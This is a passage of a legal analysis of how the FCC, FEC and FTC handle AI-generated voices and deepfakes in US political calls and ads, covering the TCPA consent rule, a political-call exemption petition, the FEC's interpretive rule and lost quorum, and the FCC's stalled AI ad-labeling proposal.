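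The case suggests that cloned voices did not create a new gap in the law on phone calls. Wohl and Burkman used only a recording and a frightening lie, and the consent rule applied without proof that the lie worked. A clone of a trusted politician's voice may persuade more people, but the FCC's case against it would be the same.

### Whether courts have to accept the AI reading

When the FCC released its ruling, many federal trial courts would have considered themselves bound by it. The Supreme Court changed that in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. McLaughlin had sued the healthcare company McKesson under the TCPA over unwanted faxed advertisements. During the lawsuit, the FCC ruled that the law does not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge followed the FCC's reading, and McLaughlin could no longer sue on behalf of everyone who had received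 the faxes.

The judge relied on the Hobbs Act, which gives federal appeals courts exclusive power to decide whether certain FCC orders are valid. People have 60 days to challenge an order. Some courts had concluded that after this deadline, trial judges had to apply the FCC's interpretations even if they thought them wrong.

The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that a trial court in an enforcement lawsuit must decide for itself what the statute means, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the dissenters, argued that people who had not used the 60 days should not get another chance years later. The decision lets either side challenge an FCC interpretation, so a robocaller can argue that an AI voice is not artificial, and a call recipient can argue that the FCC has read the law too leniently.

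The FCC had long treated text messages as calls, but since *McLaughlin* trial courts have split over whether that is right for one of the TCPA's provisions on sales calls. The AI ruling is more secure. The ordinary meaning of "artificial voice" plainly fits a computer-generated voice, so a judge who ignored the FCC would probably reach the same result. A court that rejected the FCC's view of "artificial" would still have to apply "prerecorded" to any call that plays a recording.

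The ruling is most open to challenge when applied to live conversation. A company whose AI agent talks to voters could argue that Congress was thinking in 1991 of machines that play the same message to everyone. The statute's provision on home lines gives this argument a little support, because it restricts using an artificial voice "to deliver a message". The provision on mobile phones does not contain those words, so the argument looks weak there.

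No court appears to have settled the point in a case where both sides argued it. The League of Women Voters' lawsuit came closest, since the three voters won TCPA damages over a cloned voice. But Kramer had defaulted, and because his message was prerecorded, the award did not depend on the FCC's ruling.

### Club for Growth's request for an exemption

The ruling faces a more immediate challenge from people who accept what it says about AI but want political calls exempted from the consent requirement. On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and supports candidates, petitioned the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without consent using artificial or prerecorded voices, specifically including AI-generated ones. The change would apply to political callers of any party.

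The group called its request a waiver, but the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) notes that the group is also asking for an exemption. The difference matters because the consent requirement is in both the FCC's rules and the TCPA, and the FCC can waive its own rules but not an act of Congress. It can exempt calls to mobile phones from the act only if the calls are free to the recipient, and it must set conditions to protect privacy. The U.S. Code also requires any such exemption to specify who may call, whom they may call and how often.

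Club for Growth proposed using the conditions for landlines, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), which summarizes the petition. Each caller could make up to three calls to a phone in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. Recipients would not pay for the calls. As precedent, the group cited the landline exemption for noncommercial calls, which it dates to a 1992 FCC order, and the FCC's exemptions for delivery companies' calls to mobile phones.

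The landline precedent is better than the delivery precedent. It is hard to explain to a campaign why it can call a voter's landline without permission but not their cell phone. The delivery precedent is weak because someone who gets a call about a package is expecting one, and the caller has only one piece of information to give them. A voter has usually had no dealings with the groups that want to call, and there could be dozens of these groups.

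Club for Growth also makes a free speech argument, telling the FCC that the present rules "chill important political speech." It said it wanted to use AI calling tools to reach voters before the midterms, including in more languages. It also believes the change would make polls more accurate by letting pollsters reach more people. It later argued that political speech should be treated at least as well as calls about packages and bank accounts. It also denied that its calls would be robocalls, which is wrong under the FCC's definition. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order on how people withdraw consent, uses the term for any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice.

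The Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Congress had exempted calls collecting debts owed to the government from the robocall ban, and political consultants argued that this favored debt collectors' speech over theirs. The Court agreed, but it struck down the exemption and kept the ban on everyone else, so the consultants still could not make their calls. If Club for Growth persuaded a court that the FCC's exemptions discriminate against political speech, the court could likewise end the exemption for package-delivery calls.

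Anna Gomez, the FCC's one remaining Democrat, had supported the AI ruling in 2024. She told the Associated Press that the exemption would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", and that groups with undisclosed donors were already using AI to make candidates appear to say inflammatory things (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told the same reporter that campaigns would use the calls to deceive voters when it would do the most damage. The National Consumer Law Center and Common Cause, which campaigns for fair elections, also objected.

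The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged the FCC to reject the petition entirely. It argued that unwanted calls are just as disruptive when they are political, and that there is no workable definition of the calls the exemption would cover. The second objection raises a serious legal problem as well as a practical one, because Congress requires the FCC to say which callers qualify. An exemption for "political" calls would have to distinguish a campaign's message from, for example, a fundraising scam that uses a senator's cloned voice to talk about taxes before asking for a donation.

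The warnings about deception need some qualification, because the exemption would not make it legal to fake a caller ID, hide who is calling or intimidate voters. But it would remove a rule that can be used against deceptive calls without proof of deception. For example, Wohl and Burkman's calls were political, noncommercial and came from Burkman's real number. Under Club for Growth's conditions, if they had added an opt-out and kept to three calls per person, the FCC would probably have had no TCPA case against them and no basis for the $5.1 million fine. Prosecutors could still have charged them and civil rights groups could still have sued, but under laws that are much harder to use.

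The FCC asked for comments just four days after the petition arrived, with deadlines of October 5 for comments and October 19 for replies. The second deadline was 15 days before the November 3 election, and the Associated Press reported that a decision could come in late October. On October 30, EPIC, which opposed the petition, still described it as pending, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled since.

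Club for Growth's request would still matter after the midterms, because the change it asked for would apply to every later election too. If the FCC grants an exemption, opponents can challenge it in an appeals court, but they would have a harder task than someone disputing the AI ruling, because Congress expressly gave the FCC the power to make exemptions. Their best arguments would be that the exemption does too little to protect privacy and does not define who may call.

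## The FEC's decision not to write a deepfake rule

The FCC ruled on AI voices less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls. Six months before those calls, in July 2023, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had asked the FEC for a rule applying federal election law's ban on impersonation to deepfakes. The FEC took 14 months to answer, then declined to write the rule and instead published a short interpretation of the existing ban. Seven months later it lost the quorum it needs to enforce that ban.

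### What the ban covers

The first part of FECA's ban binds only candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. They may not fraudulently misrepresent themselves, or an organization they control, as acting for another candidate or party "on a matter which is damaging" to it, or knowingly join a plan to do so. The ban on joining a plan covers only the same people, so an outsider who helps a campaign with a forgery is liable only if they count as the campaign's agent.

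The FEC defined "damaging" in 2002. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC notice that disposed of the petition, the term covers actions and communications "intended to suppress votes for" the impersonated candidate or party. Intent is enough, so the FEC doesn't have to show that a fake changed anyone's vote. But a fake meant only to embarrass a senator into switching sides on a bill would probably not qualify.

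The first part of the present ban best fits conduct like a trick from the 1972 presidential race. Donald Segretti, who was working to re-elect Richard Nixon, mailed voters a letter on the campaign stationery of Edmund Muskie, a Democratic candidate. It accused two of Muskie's Democratic rivals of sexual misconduct. Such a letter would violate the ban because the stationery led readers to think that Muskie's campaign had written it, not because the accusations were false.

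The second part, on fake fundraising, applies to everyone, including people who knowingly join a plan to raise money this way. It applies even if the solicitation does not damage the candidate.

The FEC's regulation on misrepresentation nearly copies the statute, so it gives no guidance on borderline cases. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to change that.

### Public Citizen's argument and the reply

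Public Citizen first petitioned the FEC in May 2023, but the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to seek public comment. Public Citizen filed a revised petition on July 13, and the FEC opened it for comment in August. The agency received more than 2,000 comments, including some from members of Congress and party committees.

The petition was narrower than the debate around it suggested. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to amend only the regulation on the first part of the ban. Under its proposal, candidates and their agents would break the law if they misrepresented an opponent with deliberately false AI-generated content, unless the ad clearly disclosed that the content was made by AI and did not show real events. Even if the FEC had granted the whole request, the rule would not have applied to Steve Kramer, an independent political group or an anonymous person on social media.

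Public Citizen's legal argument depended on what it means to speak "for" someone. If a candidate says in an ad that her opponent wants to cut veterans' benefits, viewers know that she is making the accusation, but if she plays a cloned recording of him promising to cut them, viewers think they are hearing him. Public Citizen argued that in the second case she is speaking for her opponent, without his permission and in order to hurt him.

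The Institute for Free Speech, a nonprofit that opposes limits on political speech, urged the FEC to reject the petition. It argued that the ban concerns who is behind a message, and that the FEC has no power to judge whether the message is true. On this reading, a candidate who runs an attack ad under her own name is not pretending to represent her opponent, however misleading the footage. The institute also worried about the effect on lawful speech, because campaigns have always caricatured their opponents and edited footage of them, and a rule on AI would give campaigns a new reason to file complaints against each other.

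The statute's wording supports the institute's position when an ad names its sponsor. The offense is misrepresenting *oneself* as acting for someone else, and a federal candidate's TV ad must include a statement that the candidate approved it. It is hard to claim that a candidate is posing as her opponent's spokesman in an ad that ends with her own face and name.

Public Citizen's reading is much stronger if the campaign hides its role. If a campaign fakes a recording of its opponent insulting a town's voters and leaks it as genuine, the campaign is speaking in the opponent's voice to people who don't know anyone else is involved. This closely resembles what Segretti did with Muskie's stationery.

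### The votes of September 2024

On September 19, 2024, 47 days before the presidential election, the FEC declined to start a rulemaking and adopted an interpretive rule that two Democratic and two Republican commissioners had drafted together. *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024) proposed to "clarify" that the statute's ban on fraud applies whatever technology a person uses, so someone can violate it with AI, forged signatures, altered documents or simple lies.

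The FEC turned down the petition for the same reason. The ban already covered AI, so the commission saw no need for an AI-specific rule. It said it would apply the ban to specific technologies case by case.

The FEC settled a point that was hardly in dispute, since Public Citizen and its opponents could agree that a letter forged with AI is as illegal as one forged on a typewriter. They disagreed about whether inventing an opponent's words counts as pretending to act for the opponent, and the FEC did not directly address this. The draft leans toward the institute's view in one sentence, where Broussard and colleagues wrote that the legal question is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party. Someone who signs an ad with their own name doesn't obviously do that.

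The interpretive rule would not settle the matter even if it were clearer, because it binds neither the public nor the FEC. It differs in this way from the FCC's ruling on AI voices, which also interpreted an old law but took a position that some businesses were expected to dispute.

The commissioners had different reasons for going no further. Allen Dickerson, one of the two Republican sponsors, had argued in 2023 that the statute did not single out deepfakes. He reasoned that if the FEC could punish them, it could also punish other doctored media and ordinary lies in campaign ads, and he did not think Congress had given it that power. Sean Cooksey, the Republican chair, wanted to wait for instructions from Congress and study how campaigns were using AI. He also objected to the FCC's plan to require labels on AI in broadcast political ads.

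The two Democratic sponsors were more sympathetic to regulation, but they did not think the FEC could do much alone. Their *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024) called the decision "a small piece of the puzzle". They hoped Congress would pass several bipartisan bills that a Senate committee had approved that summer, and noted that more than a dozen states had already enacted laws on AI in campaign ads that year. They also doubted that disclosure rules would stop the worst offenders, since a foreign agent trying to sway an election is much less likely to add a disclaimer than a campaign attacking its opponent is.

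Their last point is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, but a weak one against Public Citizen's proposal, which was aimed at campaigns. Campaigns are easy to identify, file regular reports with the FEC and usually want to avoid penalties.

### A consultant, a super PAC and a scammer

Three hypothetical fakes show how much the ban's reach depends on who makes them. In the first, a consultant working alone clones a Senate candidate's voice, as Kramer did with Biden's, and sends her supporters a message telling them to stay home. The message clearly fits the FEC's definition of "damaging", because its purpose is to suppress votes for the person it imitates. The consultant also hides behind the candidate's identity, as Segretti hid behind Muskie's. But neither part of the ban applies, for the same reasons as in Kramer's case.

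It can be hard to tell whether a consultant is an agent. In its rules on coordinated spending, the FEC defines an agent as someone with actual authority, express or implied, to do certain things for a campaign. A consultant hired by a rival campaign to produce its phone messages would be at much greater legal risk than Kramer, who said that the Phillips campaign had hired him only for ballot access work. The statute lists employees separately from agents, so a rival's junior staffer who made the fake at home might violate the ban even if a freelancer who did the same thing would not. The staffer's lawyer would presumably argue that Congress meant to cover only what people do for the campaign.

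In the second case, a super PAC runs an online ad with a deepfake of a candidate admitting to taking bribes. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate its ads with a candidate. The first part of the ban does not cover super PACs, and one that follows the independence rules will rarely be a candidate's agent. The second part does not apply either, because the ad doesn't solicit money. Public Citizen's proposed rule would not have changed this result.

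Lawyers disagree about the same ad if the opposing candidate's own campaign runs it. Public Citizen would say that the campaign has spoken for its opponent, while the Institute for Free Speech would say that it has only lied about him. The FEC could have chosen between these views in 2024, but a court might have rejected its choice. The Supreme Court ruled that June that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so a rule that stretched the word "for" would have been vulnerable.

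In the third and easiest case, a scammer calls a candidate's supporters in her cloned voice, asks for $50 and keeps the money. The second part of the ban covers this even if the candidate wins by a wide margin. The interpretive rule is plainly correct here, and the use of AI makes no legal difference.

The second part still misses some fundraising scams because it covers only people who pose as a candidate or party, or as their employees or agents. A scammer who invents an independent committee called something like "Veterans for the Senator" may not be covered. The FEC has repeatedly asked Congress for a ban on misrepresentation that would apply to everyone and include impersonating real or fictitious political committees, and has also asked it to drop the requirement that the matter be damaging. Those changes would bring the consultant's fake under the ban as well, but Congress has not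 made them. Even with them, the super PAC's ad would raise the question of what it means to speak for someone.

### How the FEC lost its quorum

The FEC's plan to handle deepfakes case by case depended on having enough commissioners to decide cases. FECA allows no party more than three of the six seats and requires four votes for most important decisions. Four commissioners must find reason to believe that someone broke the law before the FEC can investigate, and four must find probable cause after the investigation. The FEC then tries to negotiate a settlement, and if that fails, four commissioners must vote to sue. The FEC cannot impose a fine for misrepresentation on its own.

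In early 2025 Cooksey resigned and President Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had served for more than two decades. Dickerson's departure at the end of April left three members, so the commission has had no quorum since May 1, 2025. Trey Trainor left that October to run for Congress in Texas. Only Broussard and Lindenbaum remain, both Democrats. This is the longest the FEC has gone without a quorum.

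Without a quorum, the FEC cannot hold hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also cannot issue advisory opinions, which campaigns use to learn in advance whether a planned activity is legal. During the 2026 midterms, a campaign could not get an opinion on whether its AI parody of an opponent would violate the misrepresentation ban. The cycle was projected to be the most expensive on record, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026).

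The law remained in force. FEC staff still processed campaign finance reports and flagged excessive contributions and missing data. The Justice Department could prosecute knowing and willful violations of FECA as crimes, so the scammer with the cloned voice risked prosecution.

Complainants also have a slow way around an inactive commission. If the FEC has not acted on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can ask a federal court to declare the delay unlawful. The court can then give the FEC 30 days to act. If the FEC still does nothing, the complainant may sue the alleged violator directly. A candidate whose opponent had faked her voice could prove harm more easily than most complainants, but her case would probably not be resolved until long after the election.

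### The backlog

On December 2, 2026, the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 cases, and nearly a third of them, or about 100, were approaching the five-year limit on seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. Greenwood gave similar figures on December 7. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026), by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics, also put the backlog at more than 300 that day.

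The cases closest to the time limit are unlikely to involve deepfakes, because they concern conduct from around 2021 and 2022, before cheap tools could clone a voice convincingly. The FEC has until 2029 to seek penalties over a fake from the 2024 campaign, and until 2031 for one from 2026. The backlog threatens those cases mainly through delay, since investigators will have to find the people and files behind a short-lived audio clip years after it circulated.

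The staff who would do this work are also leaving. The FEC estimated that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year, and it acknowledged having trouble keeping adequate backup in important areas.

### Whether the quorum has returned

The FEC had not regained its quorum as of December 8, 2026, although it was close. Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on February 11. Stow used to work with Trainor, and Woodson, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, used to work for a former FEC chair, according to NOTUS's *Trump Nominates Two Republicans to FEC, Paving Path to End Monthslong 'Shutdown'* (2026). Stow's term would run until April 2029 and Woodson's until April 2031, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (2026).

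The nominations sat in the Senate through most of the midterm campaign. Republicans lost their majority in November and had until January to act. Former Republican commissioners warned the majority leader, John Thune, that Democrats could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely", as Greenwood reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (2026). The Senate Rules Committee held a hearing in mid-November and approved both nominees along party lines on December 1.

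Republican leaders put Stow and Woodson in a package of more than 100 nominees. On December 3 the Senate voted 51 to 36 to limit debate on a resolution for considering such a package, according to the U.S. Senate's *Votes* (2026). Greenwood expected the Senate to confirm the whole group on the evening of December 7, and Issue One wrote its headline about the FEC being "back in business" before the vote. That evening the Senate adopted the resolution, 51 to 43, but *Senate Adopts En Bloc Resolution Listing CFTC Nominees, 51 to 43* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the official record showed no confirmation. It followed the same package because the group included nominees to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. By then Stow and Woodson had waited 299 days. Trainor had waited 976 days after his nomination in 2017, according to NOTUS.

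If the Senate confirms both, the FEC will have two Democrats and two Republicans. Most decisions, including opening an investigation, need four votes, so all four members will have to agree. If any one of them left, the commission would lose its quorum again. An obvious scam with a cloned voice might well get four votes, but a complaint about an attack ad that names its sponsor and attributes invented words to an opponent would require the commissioners to settle the question they avoided in 2024. A single member who shared Dickerson's view could block an investigation.

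## The FCC's proposal to label AI in broadcast political ads

On May 22, 2024, while the FEC was still considering Public Citizen's petition, Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, announced a plan to make radio and TV stations tell audiences when a political ad contained AI-generated content. The commission adopted the proposal in July by a 3–2 party-line vote, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and published it on August 5. The proposal never became a rule. The FEC's chair objected that the subject belonged to his agency, which decided that September not to write a deepfake rule.

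### What stations would have had to do

The FCC proposal covered every radio and TV station that airs political ads. It also covered cable operators, satellite TV providers and satellite radio, but only for channels they exclusively control. A cable company would not have had to label ads on the local TV channels it carries, because the stations would already have labeled them. The proposal also covered companies that produce programs in a US studio and send them to foreign stations whose signals reach the United States.

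The rule would have applied to candidates' ads and to issue ads, which are about political matters but don't come from a candidate. When a station agreed to sell time for either kind, it would have had to tell the buyer about the rule and ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content. The station could then have relied on the answer. The FCC had not decided whether the station must ask in writing, or what it should do if the buyer ignored the question or a "credible third party" reported that the answer was false.

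If the buyer said yes, the station would have run a notice immediately before or during the ad. On radio, a clear voice would have said, "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A TV station could have used a spoken notice or shown one on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% of the picture's height. The station would also have put a notice in its political file, the online public record of requests to buy political airtime, so anyone could check which ads contained AI-generated content.

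The FCC proposed to define AI-generated content as any picture, sound or footage made with "computational technology" or another machine-based system, if it showed how a person looked, spoke or acted, or showed an event or situation. The definition covered such content whether or not it was deceptive. The FCC listed among the benefits of AI that candidates could address voters in several languages in their own voices. An ad that did this would have needed the same notice as one with a fake clip of an opponent confessing to taking bribes.

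Brendan Carr, then one of two Republican commissioners, objected to this definition in his *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024). He thought nearly every modern ad uses "computational technology" and predicted that lawyers would tell clients to label every ad to be safe. This was his best practical argument, because a notice on almost every ad would not help viewers spot the fakes. The FCC could have fixed the problem by limiting the rule to realistic depictions of things that never happened.

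### Ads outside the proposal

The proposed rule did not cover ads on social media or streaming services because the FCC's authority does not extend to them, according to the law firm Holtzman Vogel's *FCC Regulation of AI-Generated Political Ads Could Go into Effect This Cycle*. The same ad could have carried a notice on a local TV station and none on YouTube. Carr worried that people would assume the online version was real because it had no notice. That is a drawback of labeling only some channels, though without an FCC rule neither version needed a federal AI label.

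When the FCC announced the proposal, it mentioned the fake Biden robocalls and the AI-altered images from Ron DeSantis's campaign, according to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*. The rule would have covered neither, because the robocalls went out by phone and the images on social media.

The duties also fell on stations and other distributors, not advertisers. A campaign that lied about using AI in its ad would not have broken the proposed rule, and a station that asked the campaign and believed its answer would have complied. The notices would therefore mostly have accompanied ads from advertisers who admitted using AI.

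### Whether the subject belonged to the FEC

Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chair, wrote to Rosenworcel on June 3, before the FCC had released the text of its proposal. Cooksey (2024) argued that FECA gives the FEC sole authority to interpret and enforce it, including its requirements for disclaimers on political ads. His main precedent was *Galliano v. United States Postal Service* (1988), in which a federal appeals court held that the Postal Service could not impose its own disclaimer requirements on letters soliciting political contributions. He also feared that an FCC rule could conflict with whatever the FEC decided about AI, and asked the FCC to delay any rule until after the November election.

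Ellen Weintraub, then the FEC's vice chair, wrote to Rosenworcel three days later to support the proposal. Weintraub (2024) argued that neither agency had the legal power or the resources to handle the whole issue alone, so each should write rules within its own field. She noted that the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, which amended FECA, also added a disclaimer provision to the Communications Act. She left it to the FCC to interpret the Communications Act.

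Rosenworcel answered Cooksey at a public forum by saying that the FCC had for decades required stations to file records of who sponsored each campaign ad, what the sponsor paid and when the ad ran. She was "just suggesting" that stations also disclose the use of AI, according to Radio Ink's *Rosenworcel Counters FEC AI 'Chaos' Claim With Call For Unity*. Cooksey had said that the FEC planned to act on AI ads that year, and an FCC spokesperson asked why a change by the FCC would sow chaos when one by the FEC would not, Communications Daily (2024) reported. The spokesperson's question was a good reply to Cooksey's complaint about timing, but it did not address the FCC's authority.

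Cooksey claimed more authority for the FEC than FECA gives it. The act grants the FEC exclusive jurisdiction over civil enforcement of the act itself, according to the text quoted by the Free State Foundation (2024), a think tank that opposed the FCC's proposal. The FCC proposed to regulate stations under the Communications Act, not to enforce FECA. The Communications Act already requires stations to announce who paid for what they broadcast. That requirement overlaps with FECA's disclaimers, and Carr accepted that the FCC may enforce it, so FECA cannot override everything other agencies require of political ads.

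*Galliano* was still a serious obstacle, because an AI notice is a kind of disclaimer. But the Postal Service had relied on a general law against false representations in the mail, while the FCC could cite provisions that Congress wrote specifically for political advertising.

Cooksey was also wrong that only one provision of the 2002 act related to the FCC. The act wrote the duty to keep political files into the Communications Act. It also made federal candidates' right to discounted airtime depend on identifying themselves in ads that mention an opponent. Weintraub cited the second provision but overread it, because a condition on a discount is much narrower than a general power to require disclaimers.

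### Whether the Communications Act allowed the rule

The better objection was that Congress had never given the FCC this power. The commission relied largely on section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules that the public interest requires to carry out the act. It had used that section before to require honesty in on-air contests. It also asked whether it could rely on section 315, which covers candidates' airtime and political files, or section 317, which requires stations to identify sponsors.

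Carr argued that these narrower sections gave the FCC a few specific jobs in political advertising, and that the commission could not use its general power to add another. The Institute for Free Speech's *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* similarly argued that by requiring some disclaimers, Congress implied that agencies could not add others. The Free State Foundation invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle matters of vast economic and political significance.

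The entry in the political file was probably the legally safest part of the proposal. Section 315 lets the FCC write rules to carry out the section, including its political file requirements, although AI is not among the items it says a file must contain. The on-air notice was more open to legal challenge. The FCC's contest rules cover a station's own contests, not what an advertiser says in an ad. The commission asked whether section 315 could support notices on issue ads, since the section gives special on-air treatment only to candidates' ads. It also acknowledged that section 303(r) does not let it make rules for cable operators.

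Carr cited a 2022 appeals court decision, *NAB v. FCC*, for the principle that the FCC cannot make stations investigate whether a sponsor's disclosure is true. Requiring stations to ask the buyer one question seems consistent with that. The FCC only sought comment on making stations correct an ad after a tip from a third party. That requirement would have been much harder to defend, and Carr expected partisans to flood stations with tips.

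Cooksey also objected on free speech grounds, calling disclaimers compelled speech. The FCC tentatively concluded that its rule would survive even the strictest constitutional test, because it would give viewers more information without stopping anyone from speaking. But that test requires a rule to be narrowly tailored, which would have been harder to show with a definition broad enough to cover harmless computer graphics.

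### Why stations cannot censor candidates' ads

Section 315 forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, and section 312(a)(7) requires them to let candidates for federal office buy reasonable amounts of airtime. A station therefore generally has to air a Senate candidate's ad even if it contains a deepfake of the opponent. According to Broadcast Law Blog's *Broadcasters Should Evaluate Attack Ads for Liability Concerns* (2024), a station may reject a candidate's ad for its content only in extreme cases, such as when airing it would violate federal criminal law.

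The ban stops station owners from helping one candidate by editing another's message. Because stations have no choice about the content, the Supreme Court has held that they are not liable for it. An opponent shown in a deepfake can still sue the candidate who ran the ad.

The ban on censoring candidates' ads does not protect issue ads, as CommLawBlog's *Comment Deadline Set for Proposed Disclosure Requirements for AI Content* (2024) noted. A station can refuse a super PAC's deepfake, and may face a defamation claim if it airs the ad. The ban also does not apply to national cable networks or online platforms. If a candidate's campaign and a super PAC each submit an ad with the same cloned voice of a senator, a local station has to take the campaign's ad but can refuse the super PAC's, while a streaming service can refuse both.

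Carr argued that the FCC had not reconciled its proposal with this ban. If a candidate would not reveal whether an ad contained AI, the station might face a penalty for airing the ad without a notice, yet it could not lawfully refuse to air it. The FCC had asked whether a station that inquired and got no answer should count as having complied. Saying yes in the final rule would have removed most of the conflict. A brief notice before an ad doesn't obviously censor it, because the candidate's message still runs in full.

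### How the proposal ended without a rule

On the day Cooksey sent his letter, Axios (2024) warned that the agencies' race to lead on AI could end with no federal requirements. The deadline for replies to comments on the FCC's proposal was September 19, 2024, the same day the FEC turned down Public Citizen's petition. Carr had cited that petition as a reason for the FCC to stay out because the FEC was "actively considering" the subject, which was no longer true after September 19.

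In his statement on the petition that month, Cooksey also wrote that the FEC should not act because it lacked legal authority to prohibit deliberately false AI content in campaign ads. This does not strictly contradict his June letter, since he could believe both that only the FEC may regulate campaign disclaimers and that Congress had not authorized it to regulate deepfakes. But on that view, he was defending the FEC's jurisdiction over a field it had no power to regulate in the way Public Citizen wanted.

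Opponents of the FCC's proposal wanted Congress to decide. Carr repeated that view in October, when Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, introduced a bill to block the rule, according to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024). Congress did not pass the bill or write its own labeling requirement.

The dispute with the FEC was only one reason the proposal failed. The three Democrats who had voted for it kept their majority until January 2025 but did not adopt a final rule. By November it was too late for a rule to affect the election, and the incoming Republican Congress could have overturned one issued so late. Carr, who considered the proposal unlawful, became chair that January.

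The proposal still appears to be formally open. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Termination of Certain Proceedings* (May 2025) lists 2,057 inactive proceedings that the commission was considering closing, and the proposal's docket, number 24-211, is not among them. The commission closed 2,048 inactive proceedings that December, according to Radio World's *The FCC Gives the Boot to More Dormant Dockets*. The proposal is missing from the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, but the published version lists only rules likely to have a significant effect on small businesses. A future chair could revive the proposal, though the comments from 2024 would need updating.

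The FCC has been active in political broadcasting under Carr's chairmanship. In August 2026 it issued a notice on which political advertisers qualify for discounted rates, and Commissioner Anna Gomez called the notice an unlawful expansion (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC's Gómez Warns On Lowest Unit Rate 'Expansion' Ahead Of Election*). In October Gomez urged the broadcasters' trade association to resist FCC pressure over polls, equal airtime and ad rates (Coats, 2026, *FCC's Gomez Presses NAB for Louder Response to Carr Threats*). Carr said his warnings about polls did not apply to stations that report the news in good faith (Keys, 2026, *FCC commissioners clash over election-related poll warnings*).

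Carr can cite section 315 of the Communications Act on equal airtime and ad rates. The poll warnings are harder to reconcile with his 2024 dissent, in which he accused the FCC of claiming a power that would make it "the nation's speech police".

The law firm Wiley wrote in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (June 2026) that federal law did not yet regulate deepfakes in political ads, while more than 30 states had passed laws on them. No FCC rule requires a station to ask a candidate whether an ad uses AI or to tell viewers if it does, and the station still cannot refuse a candidate's ad on the grounds that it contains a deepfake.

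## The FTC's rule against impersonation and its limits

Of the three federal agencies, only the FTC has adopted a binding new rule against impersonation since voice cloning became cheap. The rule took effect on April 1, 2024, ten weeks after the fake Biden calls, and covers impersonation of governments and businesses. A proposal to extend it to individuals has stalled. A scammer who poses as the Internal Revenue Service therefore risks heavier penalties than one who poses as a candidate, and someone who impersonates a candidate only to mislead voters probably faces little risk from the FTC.

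### Why a scam is easier to reach than a lie to voters

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement that courts still use, a deception case under Section 5 has three elements. First, someone must have made a claim, left something out or done something that is likely to mislead people. Second, it must be likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably. Third, it must be material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices about a product or service. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive or that anyone lost money.

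Most AI scams easily meet the FTC's test for deception. If a caller uses a clone of a young man's voice to ask his grandmother for bail money, the claim is false, a reasonable person might believe it, and she would not pay if she knew the truth. The caller is also after money, which leaves little room to argue that the call falls outside commerce.

If the cloned voice were a senator's and told people that the election had moved to Wednesday, the FTC would have difficulty showing that the message was "in or affecting commerce", as with Kramer's calls. It could argue that Congress widened the act in 1975 by adding "or affecting", and that campaigns spend billions of dollars across state lines, but that reading would make almost anything commerce. A court would probably also consider that a person deciding whether to vote isn't acting as a consumer, and that the First Amendment protects false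 political speech much more than false advertising. The FTC has traditionally left campaign messages alone.

### Exempt companies, nonprofits and political calls

Even when money is at stake, Section 5 does not cover everyone involved. Common carriers are exempt, so the FTC could not have punished Lingo Telecom for how it carried Kramer's calls. The exemption is narrower than it once seemed, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2018, in a case about AT&T's mobile data plans, that it protects only a company's common carrier services and not its other business. The FTC has also sued internet phone companies, accusing them of helping telemarketing scams.

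Nonprofits are mostly exempt too, because the act covers corporations that do business for their own profit or their members' profit. A campaign committee or a genuine super PAC would usually be exempt for this reason, but a sham nonprofit would not. In 2015 the FTC and every state sued four cancer charities, alleging that they had taken more than $187 million from donors and spent most of it on their operators and fundraisers. The same reasoning should apply to a fake political committee that exists to enrich its founder. A consultant or software company that works for a campaign is an ordinary business and is not exempt, though the FTC would still have to show that its conduct involved commerce and was deceptive.

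The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which created the Do Not Call list, defines telemarketing as a campaign to sell goods or services or to raise charitable contributions. Political calls do neither, so joining the list does not stop them. A caller who starts with a political survey and ends with a sales pitch is no longer exempt.

### What the 2024 rule added

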